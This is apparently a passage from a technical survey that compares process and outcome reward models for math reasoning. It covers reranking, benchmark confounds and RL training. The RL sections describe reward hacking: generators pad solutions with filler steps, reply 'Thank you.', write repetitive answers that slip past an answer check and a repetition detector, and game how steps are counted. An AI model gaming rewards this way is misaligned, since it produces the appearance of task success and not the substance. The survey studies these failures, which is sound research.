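They consider a reward model that simply accepts or rejects each solution, and a procedure that picks from the accepted ones. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's solutions that are correct, $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts, and $\beta$ the share of correct solutions that it rejects. (They call a wrongly accepted solution a false positive. That is an error by the reward model, whereas a false-positive solution, as defined earlier, is a lucky answer by the generator.) With many candidates, some solution will almost certainly pass, and by Bayes' rule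 the chance that the chosen one is correct approaches

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}$$

If the reward model never rejects a correct solution, this becomes $p/(p + (1-p)\alpha)$, the ceiling in the theorem, and more sampling can't raise it.

Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time, an ORM accepts 20% of wrong solutions, and a PRM accepts 10%. Neither rejects a correct one. The accuracy after selection would be:

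| Candidates | ORM | PRM | PRM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| 4 | 61% | 68% | 7 points |
| 16 | 68% | 81% | 13 points |

The PRM is equally good in the second and last rows. A paper that tested four candidates would report about half the advantage that a paper testing sixteen would, and testing more than sixteen would change the advantage very little.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that when $\alpha$ is zero, wrongly rejecting correct solutions only slows progress towards perfect accuracy. They conclude that reward models should concentrate on avoiding wrong acceptances, but the proof covers only the case where $\alpha$ is zero. When $\alpha$ is above zero, wrong rejections also lower the accuracy ceiling. In the ORM example, rejecting half of the correct solutions would cut the ceiling from 68% to 52%.

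Real reward models give graded scores, so accuracy can fall as the number of candidates $N$ grows, as it did for the OpenAI ORM on the easiest problems. This drop is visible in a plot of accuracy over many values of $N$ but not in a single accuracy figure.

### Three sources of labels, ranked two ways

The most thorough evidence that the choice of test matters comes from Zhang and colleagues at Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team (not the Zhang group that built the entropy-regularized PRM). They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, in addition to the PRMs with Monte Carlo and language-model labels described earlier.

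For reranking, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight candidates for each problem in seven benchmarks, and the PRM's product score picked one. For locating errors, they used the 3,400 labelled solutions of ProcessBench. If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions where a model names the first wrong step, and $b$ is the share of sound solutions that it passes, the benchmark's F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

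ProcessBench scores a model by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions that contain an error and its accuracy on correct solutions. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two accuracies, so a model can't score well by marking every solution correct. The benchmark averages this score over four sets of problems, which range in difficulty from GSM8K to the olympiad-level Omni-MATH.

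| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| No labels (majority voting) | none | 66.2% | not applicable |

Best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench rank the three label sources in opposite orders. Best-of-8 accuracy varies by one point across the sources, while ProcessBench scores vary by 16. In the best-of-8 test, all three PRMs are less accurate than majority voting, although at least one of the eight candidates was right on 74.7% of problems.

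I would put much more weight on the ProcessBench ordering than on the best-of-8 ordering, because about two thirds of the best-of-8 gap between Monte Carlo and human labels comes from one of the seven benchmarks, Minerva Math, where the scores were 41.9% and 37.1%. The average gap across the other six is about 0.4 points. Minerva Math also accounts for about two thirds of the gap between Monte Carlo labels and the judge.

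Neither ordering isolates the effect of human labels, because the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of the others, covered only MATH problems, and contained solutions by a GPT-4 model. These differences mostly put human labels at a disadvantage, which makes their ProcessBench result more impressive. Only the Monte Carlo and judge rows use the same problems and solutions.

The average also hides large differences by problem difficulty. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the Monte Carlo PRM had the highest F1, 74.0, compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels and 60.9 for the one trained on the judge's labels. On Omni-MATH, its F1 was 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels and 36.1 for the judge's. It located the error in 12.1% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and accepted 54.4% of the correct ones, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. Zhang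 and colleagues attribute the Monte Carlo PRM's poor results on Omni-MATH to noise in the completions, which on hard problems often fail even when they start from a correct step.

They used this finding to build a filter that keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agree on where the error is. The filter kept about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this subset did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed, so reranking results alone would not have shown the filter's benefit.

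In *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar disconnect between error detection and reranking, using a different benchmark. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to contain several types of error, such as contradictions between steps or missing conditions. They then scored seven PRMs on detecting these errors and on reranking eight candidates from QwQ, a Qwen reasoning model. The rank correlation between the two scores, measured by Somers' D, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.05. The PRM trained with the *Math-Shepherd* method had the lowest error-detection score (47.0) but the second-highest reranking accuracy (74.3%).

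There is no sign of a correlation, but seven models are too few to rule out a modest one. The reranking accuracies were also close together, between 72.7% and 75.1%, so their order may be mostly noise.

The two studies disagree on majority voting, which beat the three PRMs in the Qwen table but reached only 56.1% in Song and colleagues' results, more than 16 points below every PRM they tested. The studies used different generators, which may explain the disagreement, or they may have counted votes differently. A program that treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers splits the vote for the right answer and weakens the baseline, but doesn't affect which solution a reward model scores highest.

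### When rejecting a lucky answer costs accuracy

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversed rankings to false-positive solutions, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Reranking tests check only the final answer of the chosen solution, so a PRM loses points for correctly giving false positives low scores.

In a hypothetical set of 100 problems with eight candidate solutions each, 60 problems have at least one sound candidate, 35 have only wrong answers, and 5 have exactly one right answer, reached through flawed reasoning. A reward model that always selects a right answer when one exists scores 65%. A PRM that judges every step perfectly selects a right answer on the 60 problems with a sound candidate. On the 5 problems where the only right answer has flawed reasoning, all eight candidates are flawed, so the PRM has no basis for preferring that one and picks it about one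 time in eight. It therefore scores about 61%, 4 points lower, even though it judged all the reasoning correctly.

The penalty arises only where no candidate is sound, because otherwise the perfect PRM has a better solution to choose. It should therefore be largest on hard problems, with weak generators and with few candidates. An experiment with eight candidates should show it more than one with 1,860. Zhang and colleagues' human annotators found that flawed reasoning behind right answers became more common from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, which is consistent with a larger penalty on harder problems.

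The PRMs differ in how often they catch such solutions. ProcessBench has 521 of them, about half from Omni-MATH. On that half, a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K correctly identified the erroneous step 28.2% of the time, while the same base model trained on the public Math-Shepherd data did so 1.2% of the time. A final-answer test either ignores this difference or counts it against the better model.

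It is less clear how much of the reversal this explains. If rejecting correct answers reached through flawed reasoning did much harm in practice, the best error detectors should rerank badly. But the Qwen team's released PRMs, trained on a filtered dataset, had the highest error-detection scores in their comparison and also the highest reranking accuracy for their size. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, 1.4 points above majority voting. Rejecting these answers does lower reranking accuracy in principle, but the three label sources differ by a point or less, so the scoring rule could equally have produced their ordering.

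A more direct test would have people read the chosen solutions and check their reasoning, as Uesato and colleagues did when they measured trace error.

### The best scoring rule depends on the labels

A Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, not whether a step is correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying these estimates makes little sense, because each one already accounts for the previous steps. The estimate at the last step covers the whole solution, so it should be the best single score.

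Two hypothetical solutions show the problem. The first reaches the correct answer by an unusual route that few completions finish. The second starts in a familiar way but makes an error near the end.

| | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, unusual route | 0.30, 0.40, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer, familiar route | 0.70, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

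The product and the minimum both rank the wrong solution higher, while the last-step rule selects the correct one. A PRM trained on step correctness would have given the first solution's early steps high scores, which would have prevented the error.

Zhang and colleagues report that the last-step rule did significantly better for several Monte Carlo PRMs, while the product and the minimum did better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. Their appendix gives the scores for two PRMs that started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. One learned from the *Math-Shepherd* data, the other from PRM800K:

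| Scoring rule | Monte Carlo labels | Human labels | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 64.3% | 64.9% | human, by 0.6 |
| Minimum | 64.9% | 65.6% | human, by 0.7 |
| Last step | 65.4% | 64.7% | Monte Carlo, by 0.7 |

Using the same scoring rule for both PRMs partly determines the result of the comparison. When each PRM uses its best rule, the two are nearly equal, at 65.4% and 65.6%. Choosing the rule on separate validation problems would be fairer, because choosing it on the test problems gives each PRM three attempts instead of one.

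The recommendation to use the last step for Monte Carlo PRMs doesn't always hold. The released *Math-Shepherd* PRM did worst with the last-step rule (64.1%, against 64.5% with the minimum). Two PRMs from the RLHFlow project, which follow the same training method, did best with the product, one of them by 1.4 points over its next-best rule. When a 72-billion-parameter generator wrote the candidates, the Monte Carlo PRM in the table scored between 69.3% and 69.5% with every rule. It's safer to test scoring rules for each PRM than to choose one based on the label type.

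The same question comes up when a general language model judges the solutions. Zhang and colleagues had QwQ mark every step right or wrong and kept the solution with the highest share of right steps, which gave 65.3% accuracy. When QwQ instead compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose to 67.6%. This 2.3-point gain from changing the selection method is several times the differences between the label sources.

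#### Low scores on the final step

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step each PRM scored lowest. If a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, that step alone decides its rank, and if it is their product, that step matters most. For four public PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses, whereas in a seven-step solution it would fall there 14% of the time by chance. The final step usually contains the answer, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that these PRMs had shifted towards judging answers, like an ORM, because their builders had optimized them for best-of-N.

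The labels may explain much of this. In a solution with a wrong answer, the chance of success reaches zero at the final step, so an accurate Monte Carlo PRM should give its lowest score there. Three of the four PRMs learned from labels derived from final answers (the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and two that use the implicit-reward method of Yuan and colleagues). Either way, when such a PRM is compared with an ORM, both models' scores may depend mainly on the final answer, so a near tie provides little evidence about step-level supervision.

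### Two large models that tie on one test

Zhang and colleagues also compared a 72-billion-parameter PRM with an ORM of the same size, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. On best-of-8 with the 7-billion-parameter generator, the ORM scored 68.9% and the PRM 69.3%. On ProcessBench, the ORM scored 38.9 and the PRM 78.3.

The ORM came from an earlier Qwen project, while the PRM was trained on the new filtered step labels, so the difference between them reflects the training data and recipe as well as the kind of supervision. The ProcessBench comparison also puts the ORM at a disadvantage. To get step scores from it, Zhang and colleagues scored successively longer prefixes of each solution. An ORM trained on complete solutions may give a prefix a low score just for being unfinished, and this one passed only about half of the sound solutions. Even so, it located errors better than several public PRMs.

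The tie on best-of-8 can shift in favor of either model. The ORM was ahead on four of the seven benchmarks, and the PRM's higher average came mainly from Minerva Math and MMLU STEM, a set of science questions. When a 72-billion-parameter generator wrote the candidates, the ORM led by 0.1 points. With 64 candidates from the smaller generator and a different set of six benchmarks, the ORM led by 1.3 points, 60.5% to 59.2%.

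AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, accounts for most of that last result's apparent conflict with the widening gap that Lightman and colleagues found. The ORM solved 11 of the problems and the PRM solved 7. Without AIME, the PRM leads by about 1 point. On MATH500, it leads by 5.8 points (87.8% to 82.0%), and the ORM scores below majority voting (84.2%). Only three benchmarks appear in both the 8-candidate and the 64-candidate tests, and on those the PRM's average lead grew from 0.3 to 0.7 points, too small a change to show a trend.

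### Search and reranking use different amounts of text

A PRM can also guide generation. In *beam search*, the generator keeps $B$ partial solutions, samples $b$ possible next steps for each, and keeps the $B$ highest-scoring results. Comparing beam search with reranking introduces another confound, because they generate different amounts of text for the same nominal $N$.

For a solution of $T$ steps, reranking $N$ complete solutions requires generating about $N \times T$ steps, while beam search with $B$ beams and $b$ candidate steps per beam requires about $B \times b \times T$. With $b = 3$, a beam of 16 generates as much text as 48 complete solutions, so the fair comparison is with best-of-48. Beam search also requires the reward model to score every candidate step during generation, while a PRM used for reranking can score all the steps of a finished solution in one pass.

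*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2025) compares beam search guided by step scores with reranking by an outcome reward model (ORM). Its step scores measure progress, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success. In the paper's example, one partial solution has a 0.60 chance of success and another has 0.30. The best next steps from the first change its chance to 0.70 and 0.55, and the best next step from the second raises its chance to 0.50. If the beam holds two partial solutions, ranking by chance of success keeps both continuations of the first, including the one that made it less likely to succeed (−0.05), and drops the continuation of the second, which made the most progress (+0.20).

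Their search ranks steps by a weighted sum of the two quantities. The estimate of progress comes from a different model or sampling procedure (the "prover"), and an ORM chooses among the finished solutions. With Google's Gemma 2 models as generators, this search was 8 to 10% more accurate than reranking with the ORM.

The plots compare a beam of $N$ with $N$ complete solutions. Each member of the beam samples three next steps, so at the same $N$ the search generates about three times as much text. Setlur and colleagues are aware of this and also report how much less compute the search needs to match best-of-128 with the ORM. Their figures for that saving are inconsistent. The abstract gives 1.5 to 5 times, while the main results section, where they say they allow for the extra sampling, gives 5 to 10 times.

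They also ran a control that separates the effect of the scores from the effect of the search. With the 9-billion-parameter generator and 128 candidates, they used the new step-trained scores only to rerank complete solutions, and gained about 4% over the ORM. Both arms used the same amount of generated text. The rest of the improvement came from searching, and the step labels contributed to that part only by making the search possible.

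When Zhang and colleagues matched the amount of generated text, the advantage disappeared. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sampled eight candidates for each next step, and they kept the one their 72-billion-parameter PRM scored highest, which generates about as much text as eight complete solutions. This method scored 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when the 72-billion-parameter ORM reranked eight complete solutions. They suggest the gap is small because the token counts are equal. They also note that always keeping the single best step leaves no way to recover from a mistake, so a search that can backtrack might do better.

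That test lacks an arm in which the PRM reranks the same complete solutions. Without it, the tie could mean that neither the step labels nor the search helped, or that good step labels made up for a poor search. An ORM can also score unfinished solutions, so a full comparison would use each reward model both to guide search and to rerank complete solutions, with the same number of generated tokens in all four arms.

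## Training a generator on the rewards

Reranking does not change the generator. The reward model scores solutions that the generator would have written anyway, so a flaw in its scoring matters only if one of the N candidates happens to benefit from it. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the generator to make high-reward solutions more likely. Solutions that the reward model overrates then become more common, including kinds that the original generator almost never wrote, a problem called *reward hacking*.

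A common training objective shows how large the difference can be. The generator earns the average reward of its solutions minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point, and a constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes solution $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward, the generator that does best on this objective writes $y$ with probability

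$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that one solution in 10,000 is a trick, which the reward model scores one point above everything else. With 64 candidates per problem, a trick turns up on about 0.6% of problems, so reranking loses at most 0.6 points of accuracy. At the optimum of the training objective with $\beta = 0.1$, tricks become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely relative to other solutions, and make up 69% of what the generator writes. Real training runs usually stop well short of that optimum, but they move towards it.

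In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tracked a reward model while training a generator on its rewards. They first trained the reward model on 500,000 extra solutions and then froze it. It was good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones at the start, but got steadily worse as the generator changed. When they kept updating it on the generator's latest solutions, its accuracy rose. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, a 2025 study of models that write by gradually refining a noisy text, reports a similar failure. The reward from a pretrained PRM climbed throughout training, but the generator's accuracy didn't improve.

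### Three designs

"Training with step rewards" can refer to two different designs, and papers usually compare them with a third that has no step rewards. If $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$, and $c$ is 1 when the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, the total reward for a solution is

$$R = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t + \lambda c$$

- Step reward alone: $\lambda = 0$. Training needs no reference answers, though building the reward model may have.
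- Answer check alone: $\alpha = 0$. There is no reward model.
- Both: $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are above zero.

Comparing a generator trained on both rewards with one trained on the answer check alone measures what step rewards add. Testing whether step rewards can replace the answer check requires a third arm, trained on step rewards alone. The two effects can have opposite signs. In an invented example, a generator reaches 48% with the answer check, 51% with both rewards and 40% with step rewards alone. Adding step rewards gains 3 points, but a team that dropped its reference answers because of that gain would end up 8 points below the answer check alone.

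A learned ORM also differs from an answer check. It estimates whether the answer is right, and a generator can exploit the ORM's errors just as it can exploit a PRM's.

### Two reward models, one starting point

Uesato and colleagues trained generators on an ORM and on a PRM, both from the same fine-tuned model. They used expert iteration, which alternates between searching for good solutions with the reward model's help and training the generator to imitate them. Here are the final-answer errors on GSM8K for three ways of choosing an answer:

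| Training after fine-tuning | Greedy decoding | Majority voting | Reward-weighted voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 22.3% | 14.1% |
| Answer check | 35.0% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| ORM | 31.2% | 17.8% | 12.7% |
| PRM | 34.4% | 17.6% | 12.9% |

With greedy decoding, the ORM-trained generator is ahead by 3.2 points, or about 42 of the 1,319 problems. The PRM-trained generator is ahead by about three problems with majority voting and behind by about three with reward-weighted voting. Which reward model trains the better generator therefore depends on how the generator is used afterwards. The trace error rates, 3.4% for the ORM-trained generator and 3.8% for the PRM-trained one, are too close to show which is better, since they differ by less than one solution in the 200 that annotators read.

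The last column also confounds training with reranking, because each generator's answers were weighted by the reward model that had trained it. Before any RL, reranking with the PRM instead of the ORM cut the fine-tuned model's error by 0.7 points, more than the 0.2-point gap between the arms. Scoring both generators' answers with both reward models would have separated the two effects.

The searches also differed. In the ORM arm, the generator wrote 96 complete solutions per problem and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. In the PRM arm, it wrote 96 candidates for each step, and the search continued from the best one. Both searches generate about the same amount of text, but choosing step by step may give the generator worse solutions to imitate. When Uesato and colleagues used step-by-step selection at test time, final-answer error was 1 to 2 points higher than when they ranked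 complete solutions. So some of the PRM arm's deficit under greedy decoding may come from the search.

They write that both reward models did notably better than the answer check under every decoding method. This is true of the ORM, but with greedy decoding the PRM arm beat the answer check by only 0.6 points, or about eight problems.

Neither arm shows obvious reward hacking, possibly because of the training method. The generator imitated selected solutions for at most five rounds and restarted from the fine-tuned weights each time, which gives it little chance to drift. The researchers also kept the reward models fixed for these arms, after preliminary tests showed that retraining them made no significant difference.

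### Adding step rewards to an answer check

More direct forms of RL give the generator more room. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model and kept the answer check in every trained arm of their main experiments. They trained their reward models on the same base, with Monte Carlo labels for the PRM. These are accuracies on the MATH test set:

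| Reward during training | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Answer check | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Answer check + ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Answer check + PRM, raw scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Answer check + PRM, clipped and differenced | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The ORM added nothing, presumably because the answer check already provides what the ORM is meant to predict. The raw PRM scores seriously hurt performance. The figures in that row come from the end of the first of five passes through the data, because the model got worse after that.

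In one example, a model trained with the raw scores began a sequence problem with sensible steps that scored above 0.9. It then kept writing steps that were just a single word or emoji. Steps containing only "ready" or "nothing" scored about 0.12 each, and the total reward reached 146. A correct answer earned 5 in these experiments, so about 40 such steps are worth more than solving the problem.

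Gao and colleagues tried two remedies:

- *Clipping* subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can't earn anything.
- *Differencing*, which they call Delta, pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. Added up from any step onwards, the intermediate scores cancel and leave only that step's own score plus the reward for the answer.

With both remedies, greedy accuracy was 0.86 points higher than with the answer check alone. Gao and colleagues tried three versions of the remedies in this experiment and carried forward the one with the best greedy accuracy on the test set, which could account for some of this small lead. Adding the refined step rewards also improved nearly every measure on larger and more specialised models.

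This controlled comparison tests adding step rewards to the training of a generator that already has an answer check. The added rewards can hurt the generator or help it slightly, depending on how the scores are turned into rewards. No arm uses step rewards alone, so the comparison can't show whether they could replace the answer check.

The evidence from DeepSeek, which trained its reasoning model R1 with answer checks, is weaker. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) says that DeepSeek's report on R1 lists PRMs as an unsuccessful attempt. Cui and colleagues write that DeepSeek reached conclusions similar to their own: steps are hard to define, step labels are hard to collect during training, and separate reward models are expensive. Neither account gives accuracy figures or describes a matched arm. DeepSeek's experience helps show what is practical at scale, but it isn't a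 controlled comparison.

### Sums, minimums and the PURE experiments

Cheng and colleagues ran all three designs. They trace the problem in training to how steps are credited. Standard RL credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the solution, while reranking often scores a solution by its lowest step score. Their method, PURE, changes the training credit to match reranking, so the worst step and every step before it receive the lowest score, and the steps after it receive nothing.

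In practice they approximate the minimum by multiplying each reward $r_i$ by a weight that is large when the reward is low:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, which they set to 0.1. Standard RL code can then add up the new rewards as usual, and the total is close to the minimum.

These invented replies to one problem show what each rule encourages. The last column adds 1 for a correct answer:

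| Reply | Step scores | Sum | Minimum | Minimum + answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| The same with ten filler steps | the above, plus ten at 0.9 | 12.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| A plan, then wrong working | 0.9, 0.8, −0.5, −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The plan alone | 0.9, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Thank you." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores encourages filler. It also encourages a generator that often makes mistakes to stop after the plan, which earns 1.7 instead of 0.9. Taking the minimum removes the reward for filler, but the minimum can't rise as a reply gets longer, so the best reply is a short one with no flaws. Adding the answer check to the minimum ranks both correct solutions highest and still gives no reward for filler.

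The experiments gave similar results. With summed rewards, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the 7-billion-parameter math model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. Typically, the model planned a solution but never carried it out. With the minimum step reward, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. At around step 270, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the step reward kept rising, because the model had started to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used step rewards alone. They attribute it to the PRM reading a reply in order, which means it scores each step without information about whether anything follows.

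The PRM treated each blank line as the end of a step. Under one way of computing the baseline for rewards, replies with fewer steps had an advantage, so the model learned to leave out blank lines and make its whole solution count as one step.

This happened even though the PRM was good at reranking. When Cheng and colleagues used it to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it reached 62.6% on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority voting.

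#### What the three arms show

These are the average accuracies on the five benchmarks, for three Qwen starting models:

| Starting model | Before RL | Answer check alone | Step reward alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Replacing the answer check with step rewards changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.8 points. Using both rewards raised accuracy by 2.7 to 5.0 points over the answer check alone. If a paper left out the "step reward alone" column, readers could easily think step rewards are much better than answer checks, when the table shows the two are about level.

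Several details make even the near tie uncertain:

- Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. This hides the collapse in the arm with step rewards alone, and a team with no reference answers would have no easy way to know when to stop.
- The arm with step rewards alone used half the learning rate of the other two.
- An appendix table gives the same five scores for Qwen2.5-7B trained with both rewards as the main table gives for step rewards alone. One of the labels is probably wrong.
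- The largest gain, 5.0 points, comes mostly from one small benchmark, AMC23, where the arm with both rewards scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, its average lead over the answer check is 0.6 points. For the other two starting models, the lead without AMC23 is about 3.4 points.

#### How many reference answers?

The arm with both rewards had reference answers for only 800 of its 8,000 or so training problems, chosen at random, while the arm with the answer check alone had them for all 8,000. So the two arms also differ in how many answers they could check. *Logs of PURE*, the project's public training log, fills in some of the missing conditions for the 7-billion-parameter math model:

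| Reference answers, of 8,000 problems | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| 800 | 53.3% | 46.0% |
| 8,000 | 50.9% | 45.6% |

The model scored 2.4 points lower with 8,000 reference answers than with 800, but the difference is 0.4 points without AMC23, so it's safer to conclude that 800 answers were about as useful as 8,000 here. In the matched comparison, with 8,000 reference answers in both arms, adding step rewards gained 2.6 points (50.9% against 48.3%), about half the published 5.0.

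The log also qualifies the paper's main claim, because the case for taking the minimum is strongest when reference answers are scarce. Training with summed rewards failed badly when most problems had no answer check. With 8,000 reference answers, enough to check every problem, it was stable too and reached 51.2%, slightly above the 50.9% for the minimum.

An answer check can also fail. In a run that used both rewards, with the step rewards doubled, the generator began to produce very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so the check passed them. Accuracy collapsed within five training steps. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such solutions no reward, but the generator switched to repeating itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed.

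### Conditional Reward Modeling

A different Zhang group from the two in earlier sections has since reported a much better result for step rewards alone. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a reward model to predict $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole solution succeeds, $S(T)$, and the reward for each step follow from it:

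$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr), \qquad r_t = \log\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

If the three steps of a solution have $h$ = 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the success probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. The rewards are −0.11, −0.11 and −0.69, which add up to about −0.90, the logarithm of the success probability. No reward is ever positive, so filler can't raise the total. The rewards divide a single estimate of whether the answer is right among the steps, so training on them can only be as reliable as that estimate.

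The researchers trained their model and several rivals on the same Monte Carlo step labels, from the *Math-Shepherd* data, and used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are averages over six benchmarks, recomputed from the individual scores:

| Reward model | Without answer check | With answer check |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | not reported |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
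| Conditional Reward Modeling | 48.5% | 49.7% |

The ordinary PRM does 6.8 points worse than the answer check, and the conditional model does 4.9 points better, although both learned from the same labels. An experiment comparing step rewards with answer checks could therefore have favored either one, depending on how the researchers turned step labels into rewards. With the ordinary PRM, Zhang and colleagues saw the reward rise quickly while the outputs became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. They did not see this with the conditional model.

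The 4.9-point lead depends heavily on three small competition sets. On AIME24, the conditional model scored 43.3% and the answer check 30.0%, a difference of four problems out of 30. On the three larger benchmarks (MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench), the conditional model beats the answer check by an average of 1.4 points on its own and 4.2 points when the two are combined. With the three PURE starting models, step rewards alone lead by 0 to 2.4 points on the same benchmarks, and both rewards together lead by 1.9 to 4.7 points. These results suggest that a well-designed step reward can roughly match an answer check during training, and that combining the two usually works better than the answer check alone.

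Zhang and colleagues also tested how much their reward model depends on step labels, though only for reranking. Their training loss has three parts. One uses the position of the first wrong step, and the other two use only whether the answer was right. Accuracy on MATH500 with 128 candidates was 56.6% with all the position labels, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none. The solutions and the model were the same throughout. An ordinary ORM trained on the same data scored 49.2%, well above the version without position labels, so much of the 18-point drop reflects how badly this design works without them. A fairer estimate of the full method's gain over outcome supervision is about 7 points.

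### PRIME: step rewards with no step labels

PRIME, the method of Cui and colleagues, trains the generator on both step-level and final-answer rewards. It uses the implicit reward model of Yuan and colleagues, which learns only from answer checks and gives every token a reward. The generator writes four solutions per problem, a program checks the answers, and the results are used to update both the generator and the reward model.

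The control used the same RL algorithm with only the answer check. Cui and colleagues report that after 240 steps, PRIME averaged 41.0% and the control 36.9% over five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. The control's seven printed scores average 38.1%, so either the 36.9% or one of the scores is misprinted. The individual scores give PRIME a lead of 2.9 points instead of 4.1. With three other RL algorithms, the lead was between 1.7 and 3.6 points.

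The abstract's headline gain of 15.1% compares the final model, after 592 steps, with the fine-tuned model it started from. Most of the improvement over that starting model doesn't require step rewards. By step 240, PRIME had gained 12.2 points over the starting model's 28.8%, and the control had gained 9.3 by the recomputed average.

Both arms of the PRIME comparison had the same supervision, a check on each final answer, so the result is not evidence for step-level supervision. The control gave every token in a solution the same credit, while PRIME used a learned model to distribute credit among the tokens. PRIME's lead of 2.9 points suggests that better credit assignment helps even when nobody labels the steps. When a PRM trained on step labels beats an answer check in RL, some of its advantage may therefore come from having a reward at each step, whatever the source of the labels.

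Cui and colleagues suggest why such rewards can speed up learning without changing its goal. Each reward is the change in a running score, so the intermediate scores cancel when the rewards are summed. In classical RL theory, rewards of this form, known as *potential-based shaping*, leave the best policy unchanged. If the rewards only sped up learning, the control should eventually catch up. In a longer run of 800 steps, however, PRIME was still 3.7 points ahead.

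The compute differs too. Updating and running the reward model made each PRIME step about 28% slower than a step of the control. PRIME needed only about 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it still took about half as much time.

Whether methods are matched on training steps or on time matters more when PRIME is compared with VinePPO, which estimates the value of each reasoning step during training by sampling completions from it. After 96 training steps with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME reached 18.8% on MATH500 and VinePPO reached 18.4%, but PRIME took 1.22 hours and VinePPO took 13.94. After 2.23 hours, VinePPO had completed 16 steps and reached 15.7%. PRIME's lead is therefore 0.4 points when the methods are matched on training steps and at least 3 points when they are matched on time.

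## Test problems: subsets, contamination and sample size

Many of the scores in the earlier sections come from the same 500 competition problems, MATH500. Yuan and colleagues describe reranking on MATH500 as standard practice. The conclusions those scores support depend on whether the models were trained on the problems, and on how large a gap between scores must be to be detectable with 500 problems.

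### The 500 problems left over from PRM800K

The MATH dataset has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As their project grew, Lightman and colleagues began labelling several solutions to each training problem, and they worried that their models would overfit to only 7,500 problems. They therefore moved 4,500 test problems into the training set, which gave PRM800K its 12,000 problems, and kept the other 500 for testing. They picked those 500 uniformly at random, and the mix of subjects and difficulty levels is about the same as in the full test set.

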